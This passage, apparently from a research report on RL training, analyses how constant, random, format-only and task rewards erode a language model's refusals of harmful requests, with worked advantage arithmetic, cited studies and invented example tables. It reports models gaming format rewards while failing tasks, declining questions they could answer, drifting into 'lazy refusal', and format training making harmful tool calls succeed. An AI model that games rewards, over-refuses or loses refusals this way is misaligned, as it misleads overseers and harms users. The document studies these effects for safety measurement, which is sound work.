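| PPO with a critic | Updates until the critic predicts 0 | Updates until the critic predicts 1 |
| GRPO with dynamic sampling | No complete batch | No complete batch |

The table assumes no KL penalty, entropy bonus or rescaling of PPO's advantages.

### Constant rewards in ordinary training

Ordinary training also produces constant rewards when every rollout on a task succeeds or every one fails. Failure is common for agents because a long task has many steps where they can make a mistake and often gives a reward only at the end. Liu and colleagues found that when a model in tool-use training solved a prompt in every rollout, the chance that it would do so again in the next pass through the data was above 80% for single-turn tasks and above 90% for multi-turn tasks.

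In an extreme case, every attempt in a run can fail. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found a correct path, so Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, had no gradient. Three methods designed for sparse rewards also failed.

Two of those methods still changed the model. One used a stronger model to help score intermediate steps, and the responses often degenerated into repeated words or characters. The other optimizes for at least one success in several attempts and puts large negative weights on failures when success is rare. On an easier graph, with a weak KL penalty, the model trained this way also produced repeated characters while its success rate remained at zero. A model can therefore change even if its task reward is zero throughout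 training, so its refusals need testing like those of any other trained model.

The model learned to solve the hard graph when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes. Updates from the easier graphs taught the model to search, and this carried over to problems that had provided no gradient. Graphs with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to explore two branches and stop. Updates from coding prompts may likewise change how a model responds to harmful requests, in a way that depends on what those prompts teach.

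A hard task can also suddenly go from producing no update to producing a large one. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, without a KL penalty, the size of the GRPO gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight responses, this limit is zero if all fail, but a single success raises it to 66% of its maximum. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that such rare successes can be harmful. In its experiments training a model on one hard problem at a time, some runs improved accuracy, but many sharply reduced it. Some rewarded responses had reached the right answer by a shortcut, such as stating it without reasoning.

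*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across checkpoints between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance. This is weak evidence that the missing gradients caused the poor performance, since a weaker model would fail more problems in any case.

A group in which every trajectory fails can still provide a training signal. *TRCA* scores individual steps as well as the final result, so two trajectories with a final reward of zero can receive different advantages. For example, a refusal at the first step might be treated very differently from a reasonable attempt that fails at the last step.

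### When a model stops trying an alternative

Training can itself create constant-reward groups by making a model give the same kind of response every time. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, using factual questions. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer lost points and declining to answer earned 0. The training questions were hard enough that answering all of them would lose points on average.

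In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained to choose between answering and declining with its first token. On 500 separate questions that the model could mostly answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, in all three seeds. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time, so it had learned to decline questions it could answer. Once nearly every rollout declined, nearly every reward was zero and the reward gradient vanished.

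The KL penalty didn't bring the answers back. If $v$ is the log-odds of answering, $v_0$ is its value in the reference model and $p$ is the current probability of answering, the gradient of the penalty is

$$\frac{d}{dv}D_{\mathrm{KL}}=p(1-p)\,(v-v_0).$$

The factor $v-v_0$ grows in size as the model moves away from the reference model, but $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster. If the reference model has log-odds of 4, which is a 98% chance of answering, the pull has size 1 at even odds and about 0.0006 at log-odds of −10, which is about 1,600 times weaker. In the collapsed model, Che and colleagues measured a reward gradient of zero and a KL gradient below $2\times10^{-10}$.

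One control set the advantages to zero only for questions the model usually got wrong, and kept the KL penalty. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 in all three seeds, which is strong evidence that the penalties for wrong answers caused the collapse in answering. In a single run with a 7B model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 updates before the model began answering again.

The same formula applies if the model loses refusals instead of answers. If training on code almost eliminates refusals on some kind of prompt, later groups will contain no refusals to reward, and the KL penalty will pull only weakly toward the old behavior. Ending training with a long stretch of constant rewards would then preserve the loss. However, the experiment used a two-way choice on the first token, and Che and colleagues note that refusals in free text remain untested.

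Dynamic sampling further weakens the KL penalty per rollout. Che and colleagues prove that discarding constant-reward groups leaves the expected reward update per rollout unchanged, while the penalty still acts once per optimizer step. If 90% of groups have constant rewards, each step needs about ten times as many rollouts, so the penalty acts about a tenth as often per rollout.

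## Format-only runs and refusals that count as format errors

A format-only reward depends only on whether a response parses. The checker gives 1 to an output with the required layout and 0 to any other. The layout may be a final answer in a box, reasoning and answer in separate tags, or a tool call with valid arguments. A correctly formatted program that fails every test therefore gets the same reward as one that passes.

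Many task rewards include a format check. In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025), an output earns a reward of 1 only if it encloses its reasoning and its tool call in the right tags and the call exactly matches the known one. A format-only control for that recipe would require the tags but not the match. Some developers also train on format alone for a while. The first stage in *RODS* (2026) scores tool-using agents only on the syntax and execution of their calls. Rewarding format alone can also raise the final score, as it did by 13.8 points in Shao and colleagues' mathematics runs.

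A format reward, unlike a random reward, depends on the response. A format-only run therefore measures one part of the reward-content effect plus any effect of the updates themselves. To separate the two, a team can add a run that shuffles the format rewards within each group.

### How a format reward penalizes refusals

Chat models usually refuse in plain prose, without a tool call, so a format-only reward that requires one treats these refusals as format errors. Suppose the reward is 1 for a well-formed tool call and 0 otherwise, and a group of eight rollouts has six well-formed calls and two refusals. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each tool call gets an advantage of +0.58, even if it is useless, and each refusal gets −1.73.

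If the model can only refuse or make a well-formed attempt, the average push on the log-odds of refusing has a simple form. Let $q$ be the current chance of refusing and let $z_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ is a refusal and 0 otherwise. Because the advantages sum to zero, the term with $q$ drops out. Refusals make up a share $1-\bar r$ of the group, so

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i(z_i-q)=(1-\bar r)\,\frac{0-\bar r}{s}=-\frac{s^2}{s}=-s.$$

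Every group that contains both refusals and attempts therefore pushes the model away from refusing. Under a random reward, half of such groups, on average, would push it toward refusing. The table gives the average push for groups of eight.

| Chance of refusing a training prompt | Groups with both refusals and attempts | Average push on the log-odds of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | −0.003 |
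| 1% | 7.7% | −0.026 |
| 25% | 90% | −0.38 |
| 50% | 99% | −0.46 |
| 95% | 34% | −0.12 |
| 99% | 7.7% | −0.026 |

The effect depends heavily on how often the model refuses during training. The rate may be close to zero on ordinary coding problems, while a dataset with security exercises or medical questions could contain many prompts in the middle rows. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a batch of 64 such prompts contains at least one refusal about 40% of the time, and the pushes all have the same sign. Counting refusals on the training prompts before training starts is therefore useful. If a large sample contains none, the format reward has almost nothing to penalize.

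*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes the same limit in training a model to refuse unsolvable problems. Refusing such a problem earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, but the model sampled refusals too rarely to learn from the reward alone. The training program therefore pairs each failed attempt with a copy that ends in a refusal.

The penalty for refusals also depends on how well the model formats its other outputs. If the group has two refusals, two malformed calls and four good ones, all four failures get −1, so the refusals take a smaller penalty than before. Once the model formats every attempted call correctly, only refusals still fail, and they take the full penalty.

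In *COPO* (2025), which gave 0.1 for a well-formatted wrong answer, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct formatted its answers reliably within 40 steps but couldn't solve the problems, so most groups then had zero advantage. Base models that hadn't learned to follow instructions still scored below 0.1 after 300 steps because they hadn't learned to format reliably. The model in *Video-ToC* (2026) already followed the format perfectly without a format reward, and adding one changed its benchmark scores by at most 0.3 points. If such a model never refuses a training prompt, a format-only reward gives every response the same score, so the run is equivalent to a constant-reward run.

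### Format as a bonus, a condition or a penalty

How a task reward combines format with success determines what happens to refusals. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL training, describes a model that earned format rewards while failing the task. It recommends making correct format a condition for the success reward instead of a separate bonus, so that a correctly formatted wrong answer scores as badly as an incorrectly formatted one.

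A harsher design scores a format error below a failed task. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used it in Agent World Model, a collection of 1,000 simulated services, such as shops and travel sites, for training tool-using agents. A completed task earns 1, a partly completed one 0.1 and a failure 0, while any format violation ends the rollout with a reward of −1. The agent must first call a tool that lists the other tools, and if it continues past one turn, it must use at least one of them successfully. As written, these rules give −1 both to an agent that declines immediately and to one that lists the tools and then declines, so refusing scores lower than trying and failing.

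The next table works out the advantages in a group with two refusals, three well-formed failures and three successes.

| Reward | Refusal | Well-formed failure | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| 1 for a well-formed success, otherwise 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| 1 for success plus 0.5 for format | −1.22 | −0.41 | +1.22 |
| Agent World Model | −1.44 | −0.16 | +1.12 |

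The rewards differ more when all six attempts fail. A reward given only for well-formed success is zero for the whole group, so it produces no update. The other three rewards give each refusal an advantage of −1.73 and each failed attempt +0.58, so training favors hopeless attempts over refusals.

A format-only run can reduce refusals more than the task reward it is meant to explain. When the task reward treats format only as a condition for success, a refusal scores zero with or without that condition, because it doesn't solve the task. A large loss of refusals in the format-only arm would then be weak evidence about the cause of the loss in the task-reward arm. When the task reward includes a separate bonus or penalty for format, the format-only arm is a much better match, provided it uses the same rules.

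### What happened to refusals in Agent World Model

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 526 of the environments and tested them on BFCLv3, a tool-calling benchmark. Its hallucination category largely tests whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none fits the request.

| Model | Hallucination score before | After | Overall score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 73.93 | 73.70 | 54.92 | 64.50 |
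| 8B | 76.42 | 70.80 | 53.83 | 65.94 |
| 14B | 77.94 | 78.37 | 61.25 | 70.18 |

The 8B model lost 5.6 points on hallucination while its overall score rose by 12. Wang and colleagues suggest the likely cause is their format reward, which "always encourages tool use and penalizes refusals." The arithmetic above makes this plausible, but the evidence is weak. The 4B model hardly changed, and the 14B model improved slightly, although it trained for only 32 steps. The training tasks also included no cases where refusing was right, so the success reward would have discouraged refusals anyway.

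Wang and colleagues trained agents without the format penalty. Format errors stayed above 20% of outputs even after 50 steps, and the completion rate leveled off below 40%. With the penalty, errors quickly fell to a low level. The comparison shows that the penalty teaches the format, but they don't report hallucination scores for the agents trained without it, which would directly test their explanation.

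In a related case, *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents unanswerable questions and a search tool that declined to return results. The search agent Search-R1, which was trained with no reward for answering "unknown," abstained in under 1% of episodes. But two Anthropic models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, abstained in only 3.2%, so a low abstention rate alone doesn't show that the reward is the cause. In both of these studies, the model should decline because it can't help, not because helping would be harmful.

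### Three ways to score a refusal

A team that builds a format-only arm has to decide what a refusal earns. There are three reasonable rules, and they answer different questions.

| Rule | What the program does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal invalid | Gives a refusal 0, as the real format check does | Could the format requirement, as written, have caused the loss of refusal? |
| Refusal valid | Gives a refusal 1, like any well-formed attempt | Does learning the format reduce refusal even when declining costs nothing? |
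| Refused prompts removed | Drops every prompt that the untrained model refuses | Does format training affect harmful requests when the training prompts give the model nothing to decline? |

Suppose refusal of harmful requests falls from 95% to 82% when refusals count as format errors, but only to 94% when they count as valid. The penalty on refusals would then be the likely cause, and the developer could fix it by making refusals valid in the format. If refusal fell to 82% in both runs, the cause would be something else about format training, such as a habit of starting every response with a tool call.

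The simplest way to make refusals valid is to define a layout for them. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives full format credit to "I don't know" in an answer box when the question is unanswerable. The prompt then needs an extra instruction explaining this layout, and every other arm needs the same instruction. The alternative is to accept refusals in plain prose, but this puts a refusal detector inside the reward, and the model may learn to produce whatever phrases the detector accepts.

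A valid refusal is also easy to format, so the reward can favor it. In a group with two accepted refusals, four good tool calls and two malformed ones, the refusals each get an advantage of +0.58, while the attempts average −0.19. *FrameThinker* (2025) reports this kind of drift in a model that answers questions about videos. A large format reward taught the model to stop using its tools, because calling a tool risked a format error and a direct guess reliably parsed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) similarly warns of "lazy refusal" in search agents, since declining takes much less work than a search of several steps. Its method lowers the reward for refusing when the question looks answerable and penalizes excessive refusal across a batch. The over-refusal in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, which also used a reward for structure, may have had a similar cause.

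A rise in refusals under this rule therefore doesn't show that format training makes a model safer. Measuring over-refusal would help to test whether it does, as would logging the parse rate separately for refusals and attempts, since the reward is neutral between them only when those rates are equal.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a reward meant to improve safety that scores format separately from refusal. A syntax score from 0 to 2 covers tags and misplaced text. Another score, from 0 to 3, comes from a judge that compares whole trajectories and can rank an early refusal above a late abort. This design is sensible for training, but it can't serve as a format-only control unless the team removes the judge's score.

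Removing refused prompts reduces but never eliminates the need to decide whether refusals count as format errors. If the team samples each prompt 64 times and drops any prompt that is refused at least once, a prompt with a 1% refusal rate still has a 53% chance of staying in. The task-reward arm also has to use the reduced set, or the two arms will differ in their prompts. Unlike removing whole prompts, deleting individual refusals during training can bias the update in the same way as dropping an agent's failed trajectories.

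### The marker experiment

*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measures the effect of a format requirement most clearly, by removing it. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 100 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The standard reward required a correct answer placed after a marker of four hash signs. In the comparison runs, the answer still had to be correct but the marker was optional.

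When scored by a strict reader, which accepts only an answer after the marker, the mean gain over three seeds was 62.7 points with the requirement and 7.3 without it. Gains without the requirement ranged from −10.4 to +21.9 points across seeds. For SmolLM2-1.7B, a model from another family, the mean gain over two seeds was 31.2 points with the requirement and −0.8 without it.

The scoring explains some of this contrast, because the strict reader relies on the marker that the reward no longer required. In one Qwen run with the marker required, the strict score rose by 64.3 points, but the gain was only 4.6 points under a lenient reader, which falls back on the last number in the response. The untrained model had already been giving many correct answers without the marker. Human annotators labeled a sample of responses from this comparison, and the gain in correct answers estimated from their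 labels was about 2 to 5 points, with a 95% interval that included a substantial loss. Most of the strict-score gain therefore came from a change in where the answer appeared.

Training a model to use one answer format can also make it less likely to follow a later instruction to use another. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to put answers in a box and then asked for the hash marker, which the model had supplied 95% of the time before training. In four of five seeds, use of the marker fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and nearly all the responses that omitted it used the box instead. In the fifth, it rose by 2.5 points. Training OLMo-2 on two formats it already followed well, JSON and XML, caused almost no interference.

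By analogy, a model that learns to open every response with a tool call might do the same for a harmful request, before it has had a chance to decline. To test this, a team can give each trained model the harmful requests twice, once with the training run's format instructions and once as ordinary chat. Refusal loss that appears only with the instructions would suggest that the format triggers it. Chang and colleagues didn't measure refusals, and their results varied so much across seeds that a single run of this test would mean little.

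### When a new format confuses the refusal classifier

A new format can cause errors in refusal classifiers as well as in answer readers. A keyword classifier that searches the opening words for an apology will miss a refusal that comes after a block of reasoning. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found rule-based classifiers inadequate for soft refusals, partial help and answers that open with a safety warning, and instead used two language models from different families as judges.

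Style can also mislead language-model judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), the share of unsafe responses that one judge missed rose by 24 percentage points when the responses were rewritten as stories, while bullet points slightly improved accuracy. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, list a preference for attractive formatting among 12 biases.

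The most relevant test for refusals is in *Style Over Substance* (2026), where Zhou, Ye and colleagues put the sentence "I can't help with that" in front of unchanged harmful text. GPT-4o-mini then changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe," compared with 0.5% when it judged the same text again. Claude changed 0.4%.

An error of this size could produce an apparent loss of refusal in a model that had become no more willing to help. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 20% of requests both before and after training. Before training, it always opens with a token refusal, and afterwards it goes straight to the tool call. With a judge that has GPT-4o-mini's error rate, the measured rate of harmful help would rise from 16% before training to 20% after.

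Format training can also increase an agent's measured harm without reducing its refusals, a problem that no judge can fix. If a test counts harm only when a harmful tool call executes, an untrained agent that writes a malformed call looks safe. Once format training fixes the syntax, the same attempt succeeds and the measured harm increases. The agent has become more dangerous, but it was already trying to comply before the training.

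### One reader for every model

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measures such effects in accuracy scores. It scores a model's saved responses from before and after RL twice, once with a publicly used answer extractor and once with a fixed extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text. The format gain is the gain that appears only with the public extractor.

For example, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points on a set of science questions when scored by an extractor that read only boxed answers. With the fixed extractor, the gain on the same responses was 9.8 points, so the other 20.8 points, or 68%, came from format. Across four pairs of 7B models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the format share was 82%, or 77% when measured with independent language-model readers. In a 32B pair it was only 2.1%, because the untrained model already boxed its answers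 when asked.

The fixed extractor sometimes biases the results. On those science questions, the gain was just 1.0 point with a public extractor that also read option letters from the text, since it caught answers that the fixed extractor had missed. Lyu also describes a trial with a Llama model in which the fixed extractor showed a 19-point loss because it couldn't read enough of the responses.

The method could be adapted to refusals as follows, though no published study has tested this version. Label all saved responses with the usual classifier $h$, and again with a fixed reader $\omega$ that ignores tags and layout and asks only whether the model declined. If $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the refusal rates before and after training, the part of the reported loss due to format is

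$$D=\big[R_0(h)-R_1(h)\big]-\big[R_0(\omega)-R_1(\omega)\big].$$

If the refusal rate drops from 95% to 80% under the usual classifier but only from 95% to 88% under the fixed reader, then $D$ is eight points, and only the other seven points of the loss remain to be explained.

Responses from every arm, including the random-reward control, need this second reading. A model trained on the task reward learns to write in tags, while one trained on random rewards may keep writing prose. If the classifier misreads tags, it would undercount refusals only in the task-reward arm, and the team would mistake this error for an effect of reward content.

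Unreadable responses need a different rule from Lyu's. An answer extractor can count them as wrong for both models, but an unreadable response to a harmful request may be either a refusal or an attempt to comply. Reporting them separately is safer, with the refusal rate calculated twice, first counting none of them as refusals and then all of them. Suppose the fixed reader classifies 94% of responses as refusals and 2% as unreadable before training, then 82% and 10% after. The refusal rate was between 94% and 96% before training and between 82% and 92% after, so it fell by 2 to 14 points. Lyu accepts comparisons in which the two models' readable shares differ by up to 20 points, which would be far too loose here. Malformed tool calls need their own category because they usually show that the agent tried to comply.

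The fixed reader also needs human checks. Lyu's independent readers were all language models, whereas Chang and colleagues had two annotators record which answer each response gave before seeing the correct answer. For refusals, annotators could label a mixed sample from all the arms without knowing which model wrote each response. Tags and tool calls may still reveal the arm, so researchers should remove formatting from the sample wherever that doesn't change the meaning.

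## From differences between runs to a cause

After training and testing every arm, a team can divide the loss of refusal among possible causes by comparing the arms in order. The table gives an invented example, in which each trained arm's rate is averaged over several runs.

| Arm | Refusal of harmful requests | Loss from the row above | What the loss reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 95% | | |
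| Constant reward | 95% | 0 points | Saving, converting and retesting the model |
| Matched random reward | 91% | 4 points | Updates that carry no information about responses |
| Format-only reward | 84% | 7 points | Payment for layout |
| Task reward | 80% | 4 points | Payment for solving the task |

The differences of 0, 4, 7 and 4 points add up to the full 15-point loss. They would do so whatever the intermediate rates were, because those rates cancel out, so the sum is not evidence that the causes are separate.

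The constant-reward arm showed no refusal loss, so a pipeline fault is unlikely in the other arms, though the judge may still misread the style those models have picked up.

The refusal rate fell 4 points under the random reward, even though that reward didn't favor any kind of response. Noise, clipping or both could have caused the drop. To avoid it, a developer would have to change the training, for example with a lower learning rate or a KL penalty, because training on a better-designed reward would still involve the same kind of updates.

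The 7-point difference between the random and format-only arms is harder to interpret, because the team matched its random reward to the task reward and not to the format reward. Suppose 95% of outputs have the right layout but only 60% pass the tests. With groups of eight and equally hard problems, 98% of the random arm's groups would contain both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, compared with 34% of the format-only arm's. The format-only arm would then have lost more refusals with about a third as many such groups, so the 7 points may understate the effect of rewarding layout. A run with shuffled format rewards would measure that effect. If it ended at 94%, the content of the format reward would account for 10 points of the refusal loss.

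The last 4 points are the net effect of adding the tests to the format check, and that figure depends on the order of the comparisons. The team could instead have trained an arm that rewards correct programs in any layout, as Chang and colleagues did when they made their answer marker optional. If that arm ended at 82%, rewarding correct programs would account for 9 points and the layout requirement for only 2. Averaging over the two orders attributes 6.5 points to rewarding correct programs and 4.5 to the layout requirement.

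Each component's share of the total loss also depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or log-odds. A fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 91% nearly doubles the number of harmful requests that the model answers, while a fall from 84% to 80% raises it by a quarter. The random updates account for 27% of the loss in percentage points and 40% in log-odds, while the reward for solving the task accounts for 27% in percentage points and 17% in log-odds. Both scales are valid, but a team that picks one after seeing the results can make the reward look more or less harmful.

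### When effects don't add up

Subtracting the random arm's refusal loss from the task arm's assumes that the update process itself reduces refusal by the same amount whether or not the reward is informative. This could easily be false. Clipping, for instance, acts on tokens whose probabilities have already moved, and a consistent reward moves them differently from a random one.

A two-by-two design tests the assumption for clipping. The team trains with real and permuted rewards, each under two update schedules. One takes eight gradient steps on every batch, so clipping can occur, and the other takes a single step, which excludes it. Continuing the invented example:

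| Reward | Refusal with eight steps per batch | Refusal with one step per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted | 91% | 94% |
| Real | 80% | 86% |
| Difference | 11 points | 8 points |

Let $R$ be 1 for the real reward and 0 for the permuted one, and let $K$ be 1 when clipping is possible and 0 otherwise. The loss of refusal $L$, in points, is then

$$L=a+bR+cK+dRK.$$

The untrained model refused 95%, so the four losses are 1, 4, 9 and 15 points. They give $a=1$, $b=8$, $c=3$ and

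$$d=(15-4)-(9-1)=3.$$

The number $d$ is the interaction term. Here it means that 3 of the 15 points appear only when the reward is real and clipping is possible, so neither cause alone accounts for them. If $d$ were zero, reward content would have the same effect under both schedules.

This interaction, too, depends on the scale. In log-odds, the real reward lowers refusal by 0.93 with clipping and 0.94 without, so the interaction almost vanishes. The same four rates would support claiming either that clipping worsens the reward's effect or that it doesn't. Choosing the scale before training avoids this problem.

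The two schedules must also use the same number of rollouts and updates. If the standard run samples 1,024 rollouts and splits them into eight steps of 128, the single-step run should sample 128 fresh rollouts before every step and take the same total number of steps. The standard run will still train on older data, because by the last of its eight steps the model has changed seven times since it generated the responses. An extra pair of runs with eight steps and clipping disabled in the code would separate the effect of clipping from that of stale data, though training without clipping can become unstable.

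### Equal steps and equal drift

A task reward pushes the model in a more consistent direction than a random one, so a model trained on it will usually move farther from its starting point in the same number of steps. Refusal might fall because of that distance, whatever the model was learning.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, provide the main evidence that distance matters. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, and measured how much it lost on unrelated benchmarks. GRPO caused much less forgetting at the same level of new skill, even without a KL penalty. The amount of forgetting followed the divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task:

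$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

To estimate $D$, a team samples responses from the original model and averages how much less probable the trained model makes them, in log-probability.

A curve based on $D$ explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. In a small image classifier, which the researchers could train to convergence, it explained 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. The researchers also tested $D$ by intervention in the classifier. They worked out which correct labels would keep $D$ as low as possible, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did. This is good evidence that the training algorithm affects forgetting mainly through $D$, at least in the classifier.

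*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. The correlation between KL divergence and lost performance was 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Some of its models drifted farther than others but forgot less. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusal of harmful requests, and *Retaining by Doing* combined all the non-target tasks in its correlation, so neither figure shows how closely refusal follows drift. Drift is still worth matching between arms, but measuring it can't replace testing refusal.

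Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training ends at the nearest policy that always earns the reward. Under a random reward, the starting model earns as much as any other, so the same reasoning suggests no drift. Any drift in a random-reward run would then come from factors the proof omits, such as noise and clipping.

In the invented example, suppose that after 300 steps the task-reward arm has a drift of 0.06 and the random arm has 0.02. At that step, the random arm refuses 91% of harmful requests and the task-reward arm refuses 80%, a gap of 11 points. The task-reward arm still refused 89% when its drift passed 0.02, around step 170, so the gap at equal drift is 2 points.

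The 11-point gap estimates what would have changed if the developer had trained for the same time on an uninformative reward. The 2-point gap shows how much more refusal the task reward removes for a given amount of drift. It leaves out most of the reward's effect, which comes from making the model drift further. A developer who reported only the 2-point gap would probably conclude, wrongly, that the reward was nearly harmless. In the same way, comparing smokers only with nonsmokers whose lungs are equally damaged would hide most of the harm from smoking.

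Matching can also introduce bias. If a few random-reward runs reach a drift of 0.06, they are unusual, perhaps because their gradients became unstable, which may have damaged refusal separately from the drift. Comparing them with ordinary task-reward runs would make random updates look worse than they normally are. A better method is to save checkpoints throughout every run, plot refusal against drift for each, and compare the curves at the same drift.

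This works only where the curves overlap. To compare the arms at 0.06, the team would have to train the random arm for longer. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved, and noise moves them by a distance that grows with the square root of the number of steps. Drift from noise should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so the random arm would need about 900 steps, three times as many as the task-reward arm. The team therefore can't match the arms on both drift and number of steps.

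The prompts for measuring drift should not include harmful requests, but could be coding prompts or neutral conversation. If a model refuses every harmful request at the same rate and otherwise complies, two runs that lower this rate and drift equally on those requests must end with the same refusal rate. Comparing them would therefore never show a gap in refusal.

The arms also need to be trained at the same numerical precision. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the 16-bit format bfloat16 rounded many small RL updates to zero, which made the updates look sparse, and that they no longer looked sparse in 32-bit training. A control trained in a lower-precision format could drift less for this reason alone.

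### Counting runs instead of prompts

The comparison tests the effect of a training procedure, and each run is one trial of it. A chance event early in a run affects the model's answers to every test request, so 500 answers from one model are not 500 independent trials of the training.

Ignoring variation between runs makes weak results look strong. If a team does five runs per arm and tests each on 500 requests, it has 2,500 labels per arm. If it treats those labels as independent, the 4-point difference between the format-only and task-reward arms has a 95% interval of about ±2.1 points and looks convincing. But if the runs in each arm have a standard deviation of 4 points, the correct interval is about ±5.8 points, and the true difference could be zero.

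More requests help only up to a point. If $p$ is the refusal rate, $m$ the number of requests and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the spread that training itself causes, the variance of the measured rates is roughly

$$\sigma^2=\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}.$$

With 500 requests and a refusal rate of 80%, the second term corresponds to 1.8 points. A measured standard deviation of 4 points then implies about 3.6 from training, and adding requests cannot reduce the total below that. With ten requests, the second term corresponds to 12.6 points, which probably explains why two runs with identical settings differed by 20 points in refusal rate in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026). That test had ten prompts, so the difference was two responses. *What Broke & Why* similarly describes a ranking from 36 test samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

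Sampling adds noise even when the weights stay fixed. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four chat models on 876 harmful prompts with 20 combinations of temperature and sampling seed, and the label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts. Taking several samples per request reduces this noise but doesn't measure how results would differ with another training run.

Little evidence has been published on how much refusal varies between RL runs. In supervised fine-tuning, *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points in attack success, each from only three seeds. Assuming a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 2.5 from so few runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from 1.3 to nearly 16. The most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) is a small Llama model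 whose harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five runs, which suggests a standard deviation near 4 points.

The spread between runs also depends on what the test measures. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one configuration with three seeds. Every run reasoned in the intended language throughout, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. So a team can't assume that refusal is stable across seeds just because coding scores are.

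To detect a true difference $\delta$ in 80% of experiments, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs per arm is approximately

$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With a standard deviation of 4 points and a difference of 5 points, the formula gives 10 runs, or 11 after a small-sample correction. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it gives 16. For the invented example, the table uses the 4-point standard deviation and includes the correction.

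| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval with five runs per arm | 95% interval with ten runs per arm | Runs per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and random | 4 points | −1.0 to 9.0 | 1.1 to 6.9 | 10 |
| Random and format-only | 7 points | 1.2 to 12.8 | 3.2 to 10.8 | 7 |
| Format-only and task | 4 points | −1.8 to 9.8 | 0.2 to 7.8 | 17 |
| Random and task | 11 points | 5.2 to 16.8 | 7.2 to 14.8 | 4 |

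The first comparison has a narrower interval than the other 4-point difference because only the random arm varies between training runs. The interaction in the two-by-two design needs far more runs because its estimate combines the errors of four averages. Detecting a 3-point interaction would take about 56 runs in each cell, so most teams could detect only a large one.

Neighboring differences also share an arm, so an error in that arm's average shifts both. If the format-only runs happen to average 3 points too low, rewarding format appears to lower refusal by 10 points instead of 7, and rewarding task success appears to lower it by 1 instead of 4. In this example, five runs per arm would be enough to show that the reward mattered, but not how much of its effect came from rewarding format and how much from rewarding success.

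*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) recommends Welch's t-test, which allows the two arms to have different spreads. The paper suggests about 20 seeds when the difference between the arms equals one standard deviation and 5 to 10 when it equals two. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a comparison of two versions of a control algorithm was not significant with five seeds but gave a p-value of 0.0037 with ten. Researchers have to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result becomes significant produces too many false positives.

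An average can also differ from the result of every run. The random arm's 91% could come from ten runs near 91%, or from eight at 95% and two at 75%. In the second case, the procedure usually does nothing and occasionally does serious damage. Similarly, in an experiment by Mao and colleagues, one run in sixteen produced nearly all of a gain. Plotting every run shows which case applies, and a safety team may care more about the share of runs that fall below some limit than about the mean.

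### Showing that two arms agree

Several useful conclusions depend on two arms having the same refusal loss, for example that random updates did no harm or that the format requirement explains the whole loss. A non-significant difference doesn't establish this, because a small experiment rarely finds a significant difference even when the arms do differ.

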